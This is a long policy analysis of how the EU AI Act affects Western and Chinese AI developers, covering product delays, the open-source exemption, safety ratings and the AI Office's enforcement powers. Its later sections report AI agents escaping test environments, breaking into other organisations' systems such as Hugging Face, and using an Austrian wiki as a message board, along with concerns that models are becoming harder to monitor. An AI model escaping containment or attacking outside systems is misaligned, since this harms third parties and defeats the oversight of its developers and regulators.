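| Dots, 29 September 2026 | Delayed for individuals | 64 days | Computing power, for the limited launch in general | Data protection or launch order | Le Recul |
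| Claude Duet, 21 October 2026 | Not yet released to consumers | Still missing on 3 December | – | Unclear; still a research preview | Faisal |

### Meta's Llama models and its refusal to sign the Code

Meta's decision to withhold multimodal Llama models from the EU followed a dispute over training data. In June 2024, Meta said it wanted to train its models on European users' public posts so that they would better reflect Europe's languages and culture, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. EU regulators had told the company that training on data from its social networks might break privacy law. In July, Meta withheld the multimodal models but kept the text-only Llama 3.1 available in the EU, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Meta said the problem was how to comply with the GDPR, and the AI Act's model duties don't explain why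 it withheld only the multimodal models.

Meta also had less to lose by withholding Llama from Europe than rivals that sell access to their models, because it let people download Llama for free. Bradford's argument assumes that companies need European revenue, so it applies less strongly to a free model. Meta charges for Muse, however, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month alongside a free version, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta kept multimodal Llama out of the EU indefinitely but brought Muse there within three months, as we would expect if revenue mattered.

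Meta did not delay or withhold in the EU any model it released publicly in the first five months of 2026, although it had refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta has also published training-content summaries, which it would have little reason to do for models it meant to keep out of Europe. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) later announced the Muse agent's arrival in the EU on 7 December.

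Refusing to sign the Code has not led Meta to abandon the European market. But the exclusions in its older licences show that it can easily bar Europeans from using a model by adding a clause. Enforcing that clause against people who have already downloaded the files would be much harder.

### Personal agents launched in 2026

The three personal agents provide more recent evidence, since they all appeared after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. A Dot runs continuously on its own computer in the cloud, reads services such as email and calendars, and contacts its user when something needs attention. OpenAI did not offer Dots to Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), but it let Business Premium customers use them everywhere.

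That exception makes the model duties an unlikely cause of the delay. Dots use GPT-6 Astra (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI Dots*), so European businesses were already using the model through Dots while individual subscribers waited. Making individuals wait therefore did not postpone OpenAI's duties for that model.

Data protection would explain the division between businesses and individuals somewhat better. An agent that reads someone's email handles a great deal of personal data, including data about people who never agreed to use the agent. Under the GDPR, a company that gives such an agent to its staff is usually responsible for much of that data handling. OpenAI has more responsibility when it deals directly with individuals. It hasn't said that data protection was the reason.

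OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave different reasons for the small launch. He told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that starting small would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used Dots. These reasons explain why OpenAI began with its more expensive plans, but not why Americans on the Pro plan got Dots before Europeans on the same plan. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to both individual subscribers in Europe and the cheaper Plus plan. It credited efficiency improvements for the Plus access, so computing power may also have affected the European date.

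Muse looks more like an ordinary staged launch. Meta expanded it from the United States to Canada, then to the UK in November and the EU in December. British users waited for most of the same period as EU users, although the AI Act doesn't apply to them. The DMA may have caused the further delay in the EU, but iTouch.hu reports that Muse isn't currently one of the "core platform services" that the law regulates. Meta has not confirmed whether Muse's connection to WhatsApp works throughout the EU, so Europeans may still have a reduced version.

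OpenAI also still offers ChatGPT Wallet, which lets people pay for purchases inside the chatbot, only in the United States. European rules might delay a payment service in Europe, but they can't explain why it is also unavailable in Canada and Australia. A count of products missing from Europe is therefore more useful if it also shows how many other countries lack them.

### Mythos and other restricted models

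In early 2026, European companies and most American ones couldn't freely buy some of the most capable American models. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, as AI Central describes. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind to approved users. These limits applied everywhere, so they are not evidence that developers withhold models to avoid EU rules.

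US export controls then created a more direct barrier, leading Anthropic to withdraw Fable, a model that had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. The GovAI researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now limit European access to frontier models more than regulation does. Proton, which sells privacy software to European customers and so has an interest in the argument, also says that the US government decides who can use American technology.

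By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that the Commission wouldn't say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. Without that information, outsiders could easily fail to notice when a developer offers a restricted model to American companies but not to European ones.

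The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) suggests that Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos could become a model for other developers, who would give dangerous capabilities to defenders before attackers can get them. It also describes a future in which open-source developers adopt similar safety practices, partly to keep access to markets such as Europe's. That would be a form of the Brussels effect. Anthropic's decision is not an example, because no known EU requirement led the company to restrict Mythos.

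### Whether developers have blamed the model duties

Companies cite the AI Act as a reason for releasing products late in the EU. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the Act, the DMA and data protection law among the most common explanations for late products. In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the DMA, Meta's to the GDPR and OpenAI's to the AI Act.

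The OpenAI delay is the closest to an exception, but it came nine months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. A company that blames the Act for delaying a chatbot feature may mean the Act's rules for AI systems, which ban some uses outright, rather than those duties.

Meta's Kaplan said that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers. He gave this as a reason for not signing it, but did not say that Meta would keep a model out of the EU because of it. The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence in their data that the AI Act had caused any delay or non-release. One of them, John Lidiard, told Markeviciute that the GDPR was the regulation primarily responsible.

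This absence of complaints is reasonably good evidence for the first year, because companies that opposed the Code had a strong reason to publicise any model they withheld. It is weaker evidence for the months since August 2026, because a developer answering the AI Office's questions may not want to criticise the rules in public, and the Commission can now restrict models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

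### What regional versions mean for worldwide adoption

The cases show that companies can divide their products by region when they want to. OpenAI varied access by country and subscription type, Meta used a licence clause, and Codex has a different default setting in Europe. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) also includes respect for local laws in its approach to adapting AI to different countries. If the EU required an expensive safeguard that worked through a product's settings, a developer could probably limit it to European users.

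That supports the sceptics less than it might seem to, because Bradford's theory never implied that features would be the same everywhere. It matters more whether the underlying models differ. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, and nothing suggests that OpenAI trained a separate version for Europe when it opened them to individual subscribers. Any safety training OpenAI gave the model therefore also protects Americans, whatever the company's reason for it.

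A model that arrives late but unchanged in the EU doesn't show that EU rules shaped it. The developer may have built it to European standards from the start, or those standards may never have required a change. Clearer evidence would be a model that a developer altered during the delay to satisfy the AI Office, then released worldwide in that form. None of the cases in the table fits that description.

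There is also no clear example of the delay sceptics predicted, in which a developer launches a model in the United States while it finishes testing the model for the EU. The absence of delayed models in early 2026 counts against that prediction, at least for the four companies GovAI studied. The remaining delays mostly last a few months and affect particular products. Companies that eventually release those products in Europe evidently still want European customers, which is Bradford's first condition. Multimodal Llama remains the main exception, and Meta attributed its absence to a different law.

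## What Chinese and other non-Western developers do

Bradford's theory assumes that a company wants European customers enough to accept European rules. That is true of OpenAI and Google, but less so of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that lets anyone download its models and has most of its users outside the West. None of the leading Chinese developers has signed the EU Code, and little public evidence suggests that the EU rules have changed how they work.

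### The EU representative and the open-source exemption

Uploading a model's weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the EU market, and the European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat the developer as the provider even if another company runs the repository.

A foreign developer must appoint an EU representative before releasing a model, and the representative is responsible for ensuring that the model meets EU rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54*. A representative who believes that the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. Friedl (2025) notes that the GDPR and several other EU laws also require foreign companies to have a representative, so that people in the EU have someone to contact.

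The exemption for open-source developers covers this duty and the two documentation duties. The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly open. Publishing these does not reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the exemption does not cover the two duties on training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission also counts some indirect forms of payment, such as requiring users to hand over personal data or offering the model only on the developer's own ad-supported website. Developers may sell optional services alongside a free download. DeepSeek can therefore probably charge for access to a model on its own servers and still claim the exemption, as long as people can download the same model freely. If Alibaba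 or ByteDance offered a model only through a paid cloud service, the company would need a representative and full documentation.

The exemption ends when a model counts as a systemic-risk model, which usually depends on how much computation its training took. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of tokens in its training data. By this estimate, a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and is trained on the same data takes 1.2 × 10^25, so its developer has to appoint a representative, write the documentation and meet all the duties in Article 55.

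This favours developers that train efficiently. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) contrasts this with the hundreds of millions that Western competitors typically spend. A developer whose model stays under the threshold can keep the exemption unless the Commission designates the model.

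DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to make that model comply with the EU rules. Its V4 model came out in 2026 and had no grace period.

### European companies that modify Chinese models

A Berlin company that adapted a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would become a provider only if its changes used more than 10^24 operations, a third of the original amount. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so the Chinese developer usually remains the only provider. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold.

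The limit can be much lower if the Chinese developer doesn't disclose how much computation it used and the Berlin company can't estimate it. The Commission then replaces the unknown figure with the threshold for general-purpose models, 10^23 operations. The limit becomes a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^22, which is a thirtieth of the limit in the first case. A Chinese developer that doesn't disclose its training computation could therefore make a European customer responsible for documenting its own modification.

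The obligations are heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. A company that modifies it enough to become a provider must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the new version. That would give a small European firm a strong reason to make only minor changes.

### What Chinese developers have signed and published

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. The training-content summary is a better test of whether EU rules reach these companies, because even non-signatories have to publish one. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found none from Alibaba or Moonshot, whereas Meta, another non-signatory, has published some. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Z.ai or ByteDance has published any, or whether any of the five Chinese companies has appointed a representative under the AI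 Act.

More is known about how three of these companies handle safety. Seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the Chinese companies' grades with those of Meta and Mistral.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | D+ | F |
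| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D+ | D- |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and the institute had found none in late 2025 either. In the meantime, as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated theirs. This suggests that Western regulation influenced the Western companies much more than the Chinese ones. But Mistral, a French company that has signed the whole Code, came last and had no published framework, so having more at stake in Europe doesn't guarantee better public documents.

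The Chinese companies' grades did not improve as EU enforcement approached. Between the winter and summer editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-, while Alibaba stayed at D-. Z.ai had said in the winter edition, the *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but the experts still gave it a failing grade in that area in July.

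Some of these low grades may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than bad practice, because the experts relied on public evidence and a survey that only Z.ai, of the three companies, answered. They found Z.ai the most open of the Chinese companies, though Alibaba disclosed the most about misalignment, meaning its models' tendency to act against people's intentions.

Chinese developers do better on ordinary technical documentation, where Dalerci and colleagues found Chinese models level with European ones. Developers who want others to build on their downloadable models have to explain how the models work, but they have less commercial reason to explain how they would handle a dangerous capability.

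### DeepSeek and European privacy law

DeepSeek's dealings with privacy regulators are the best available guide to how it might treat the AI Act. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The regulator found that Italians could still use the website, and on 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing their data. The ban was still in force a year later.

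DeepSeek cooperated much more readily in South Korea, where it worked with the regulator and restored its service within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj call this pattern "selective engagement" and attribute it partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests.

European pressure had some effect on DeepSeek, which appointed a GDPR representative in late May 2025, about four months after the Italian ban. This change was specific to Europe. If DeepSeek treats the AI Act the same way, we should expect it to appoint a representative or file documents when the AI Office insists, but not to reorganise its safety work.

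DeepSeek can wait because it has grown so much elsewhere. Its downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released R1. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that put its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa. They conclude that access to wealthy markets did not give regulators the leverage that the Brussels effect depends on.

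ByteDance and Alibaba have more to lose, because ByteDance's TikTok and Alibaba's AliExpress have many European customers. They also face a larger maximum fine. The limit is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €100 billion up to €3 billion. If EU rules change any Chinese developer's conduct, ByteDance or Alibaba will probably be the first. Neither has signed the Code, which suggests that even they see little benefit in doing so.

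### Chinese regulation and voluntary commitments

Chinese developers also have domestic reasons to test and document their models. The Future of Life Institute thinks the ratings of all three Chinese companies reflect China's regulatory environment more than any safety leadership of their own. That environment includes binding national laws, local rules and voluntary technical standards.

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. They require providers of some public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. They also require developers to use lawful sources of training data and respect intellectual property. A Chinese company that keeps records of its data may therefore be doing so to comply with China's rules rather than the EU's. The measures are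 largely about the content that services show the public, so they give developers less reason to test for loss of control, one of the four risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice.

Z.ai has safety procedures but hasn't published a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, it has a written policy of promptly informing a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, but it doesn't promise to tell the public. It also has 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety. The Code similarly lets signatories keep their full frameworks private, because they send them only to the AI Office. The experts who graded Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek criticised the companies for relying on government guidance, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential risk.

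Voluntary commitments have produced few public documents. Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI never published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed separate safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These included testing models for dangerous behaviour before release.

All of this began before August 2025, so a new safety test at a Chinese company would not by itself be evidence of EU influence. A training-content summary that follows the Commission's template would be much better evidence, because no Chinese rule requires one.

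### Naver and G42

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, show that developers outside the West can publish safety frameworks without pressure from the EU. Both made the same promise in Seoul as Zhipu but, unlike Zhipu, published a framework before the EU duties began. Neither has signed the EU Code.

They had other reasons to make these commitments. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit and was preparing its own AI law. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and G42 needed to persuade the US government that it could be trusted with advanced American chips. These relationships seem to explain the commitments better than the European market does, since that market matters little to either company.

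Their frameworks also did not move visibly towards the Code in its first few months. In METR's December 2025 comparison, neither framework listed harmful manipulation as a risk, though the developers had not signed the Code and so were not obliged to include it.

### Whether the AI Office has questioned Chinese companies

The AI Office's requests for information in August 2026 went to unnamed companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the companies as located across the world.

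Chinese companies were probably among them, though "Asia" could also mean South Korea, Japan or the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba and Moonshot appeared to lack a training-content summary, which was one of the office's criteria for its copyright questions. The office was also hiring 38 more people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2026).

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that had ignored the office's informal approaches would therefore be more likely to get a formal request, so a request to Chinese developers would not necessarily mean that the Commission considered them worse than others.

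The requests also show what the office now expects of developers. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they should have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, so it benefits when companies take the duty to appoint a representative seriously. A developer relying on the open-source exemption could reply that it doesn't need a representative, but it would still have to show that its licence and model qualify.

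### Enforcing the duties on downloadable weights

The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can comply by cutting off European users. If it has published the weights, it can delete the original files but not the copies people have already downloaded. If the licence is permissive, anyone with a copy can upload the model again.

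The open-source exemption makes enforcement harder because it removes the need for an EU representative when the Commission may have no other contact in Europe. The Commission could still legally fine the developer, but it might struggle to collect the money if all the developer's staff and assets are in China. If the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk, the exemption would end and the developer would have to appoint a representative, but the Commission would still need a way to enforce that requirement.

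One advantage of published weights for regulators is that the AI Office can download and test the model without the developer's help. It could then warn European companies about a dangerous model even if the developer never responded to its inquiries. But it could not learn much this way about the training data or the developer's internal decisions.

Regulators can also pressure the companies that distribute a model. The Berlin data protection authority tried this against DeepSeek's app by sending Apple and Google notices under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christakis and Raj consider the approach both promising and risky. A similar notice to Hugging Face might lead it to remove a model's page, but no one has tested whether a missing training-content summary makes a model illegal content under that law.

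Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that such websites could take the less drastic step of automatically checking whether a model needs AI Act documentation and giving its owner a template. They also suspect that many developers wrongly assume they qualify for the open-source exemption just because they have published a model on Hugging Face. An automated check could correct that mistake for both Chinese and European developers, but those who don't intend to comply could ignore it.

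In one example from their study, the owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it had retired them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". Removing a model from a public repository applies to users worldwide, so EU rules could affect what people outside the EU can download. But these models were old and the company also wanted to clear them away, so it gave up little by retiring them.

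European customers may have more influence over Chinese developers than regulators do. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider or choose another supplier. For now, the low price of Chinese models attracts many of them. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that authorities worry about businesses adopting Chinese models without understanding the risks, sometimes through open-source software that relies on them. A company that doesn't know it is using a Chinese model can't ask the developer for better documentation.

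Weak enforcement against Chinese developers could also affect Western ones. CSIS's *DeepSeek* cites European officials who said the company's success might start a race to the bottom, in which developers neglect basic safeguards to release similar models faster. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider whether other companies offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If a Chinese developer publishes such a model and the EU can't make it improve those safeguards, Google would have more reason to accept more risk in its own release.

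## How far the AI Office can press developers

The AI Office may struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no assets in Europe, but American developers with paying customers there can't easily ignore the Office. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and impose fines. By early December, it was known to have used only its power to demand documents. It had come closest to using the other powers against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

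### From a request to a recall

A case normally starts with a request for information. The Commission can ask for the documentation that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and Euractiv reports that the company can be fined for ignoring it.

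If a developer's answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the office demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it for these evaluations. Evaluators can get as much access as the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would stop the company from learning how the office tests models.

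The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with model developers over at least the previous 12 months. Few organisations know how to test frontier models, and two that do, METR and Apollo Research, now have agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but a developer could object to an evaluator that works with a competitor.

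The Commission can then order measures under Article 93. It can tell a developer to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and EU representatives. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists only one condition for a recall, that it be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the Commission could therefore recall a model without the evaluation it needs to order safeguards, although a court would probably expect it to have considered milder measures first.

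Before ordering any measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can resolve an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

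In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because the power to issue it comes from the Commission's procedural rules and isn't in Article 93.

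Developers can be fined if they intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, give incomplete or misleading information, refuse access to a model or disobey an order. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine in every case is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for failing to provide information or access, but the Act contains no such limit.

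Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to fine a developer. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court doesn't count. The Commission could therefore still fine a developer in the 2030s for something it did in the summer of 2026, and the absence of fines after four months doesn't mean the Commission has decided against them.

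The July 2026 amendments to the Act left all these powers as they were. The Commission's online version marks every amended passage, and it marks none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. Christoph had expected this in May but noted that the draft amendments would give the AI Office more work by making it the only supervisor for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms.

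### The maximum fine and the value of EU sales

The AI Act's maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is 3% of worldwide turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion. An actual fine could be much smaller, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made in the EU Code. In July, the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under the Digital Markets Act, about a tenth of the AI Act's maximum.

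Losing the European market could cost a developer more than the fine. If a developer makes 15% of its sales in the EU, which is Siegmann and Anderljung's lowest estimate of the EU's share of the world AI market, the maximum fine equals a fifth of its annual EU sales, or about 73 days' worth. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from AI models, so an order that kept those models off the EU market for three months would probably cost them more than the maximum fine.

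Lost revenue overstates what a developer loses by leaving the EU, because the developer also saves the cost of serving European customers. A fine, however, comes entirely out of profit. If a developer earns 15% of its worldwide turnover in the EU and keeps 20 cents of every euro of those sales as profit, leaving for a year loses it profit equal to 3% of its turnover, the same as the maximum fine. On these assumptions, it would only break even by leaving if it expected the maximum fine every year.

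The comparison is different for Alphabet because the Commission would count its advertising revenue when calculating the fine. If a fifth of Alphabet's turnover depended on its AI models and 15% of that came from the EU, a year of EU sales from those models would be worth 3% of its turnover, or €9 billion, which is also the maximum fine. If less than a fifth depended on the models, the maximum fine would be larger than the revenue Alphabet would lose by withdrawing them from the EU for a year.

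The maximum fine is also relatively low for fast-growing companies, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. A developer whose sales have since doubled would pay at most 1.5% of its current sales. If it also made 15% of its sales in the EU and kept a fifth of them as profit, losing those sales for about six months would cost it as much as the maximum fine. A long restriction could therefore hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than a fine, while the fine may be the stronger threat to Google.

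### The year before the powers began

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had to meet their duties, but the AI Office could not force them to. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel during that period. But the Commission did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was apparently no panel to send alerts for ten of the twelve months.

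The office relied mainly on informal contact instead. Mätzler describes its approach in this period as very cooperative. This contact may have changed what some companies did, but outsiders have almost no record of it.

The first serious incidents became public just before the year ended. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

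It is unclear how quickly the EU heard about the OpenAI incident. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to a Chinese business news site (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post.

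When its powers began, the AI Office opened three channels for reports from outside. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the office's authority. Companies that build on a model can report its developer for poor documentation or security, and people who work with AI developers can report problems confidentially. The whistleblower channel could matter most, because the office might learn through it about an incident that a developer hadn't reported.

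### Requests for information and possible proceedings

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information". All recipients had to explain how they met the general duties, and developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that week that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people, or an AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of models after release. Other requests concerned copyright. The EU Code covers several of these topics in detail, so the answers should show the office whether signatories are keeping their commitments.

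At first, it wasn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some developers. Pressure on both companies increased in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before confirming it, as Cornelißen notes.

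Regnier said on 11 September that it was time for these companies "to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. According to the European Commission, the panel also discussed how well people can monitor models and what could happen if AI systems improve themselves.

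By mid-October, the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily but that the office considered them insufficient. This is the clearest known case of the office moving from informal requests to using its powers. Virkkunen said the requests to leading developers also covered whether they ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

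In November, the Commission went on to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

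This is a fairly normal pace for the Commission. The Digital Services Act's rules for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later investigated TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take compliance more seriously.

### Whether the Act covers incidents during testing

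The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic depend partly on whether the Act covers the tests in which their agents broke into other organisations. Under Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority can point to this fairly plain wording and to the Act's introductory text. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, that text says lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and innovation, and it applies the exclusion to product-oriented testing as well as pure science. Developers must still obey other EU laws during testing, so the exclusion doesn't allow them to break into other people's systems. A lawyer for OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore argue that prosecutors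 and victims can respond without the AI Act.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg instead said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the Commission would punish a developer for not foreseeing and reducing a risk, and would use the incidents as evidence.

Article 55 gives this theory some support because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its release and use. If the exclusion covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The developers could reply that Article 55 requires them to assess those risks only once they place a model on the market, and that the guidelines can't override the Act.

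The exclusion covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not help a developer whose model was already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face incident was its flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it would have to argue that testing a model on the market still counts as testing before release. It would have a better argument if it was testing a new version that customers couldn't yet use.

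The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions" either. The Commission could argue that a test takes place in the real world once an agent reaches another company's live systems. But both developers apparently meant to keep their models inside a closed environment, so a court might decide that an accidental escape isn't the kind of testing lawmakers had in mind.

Article 2(6) separately excludes models that exist only for scientific research and development. This exclusion is unlikely to protect models that companies sell or plan to sell.

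The Commission also has to connect the incidents to Europe, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", which may be why it asked where the EU was affected. Hugging Face is an American company, so OpenAI's use of an Austrian website is a more obvious link. But a court might not require a European victim if the same weakness in a developer's testing could just as easily have harmed one.

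OpenAI's incident report suggests that the company treated at least some such incidents as possibly covered by the Act, although it may have reported this one as a precaution. The Commission's case seems reasonably strong for models already on sale and much weaker for prototypes. If the Commission loses on prototypes, a developer could have a serious accident with an unreleased model and have no duty under the Act to tell the AI Office.

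### The AI Office's staff

Reports of how many people work on AI safety at the office differ slightly. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July, Stan said the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Two days later, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34.

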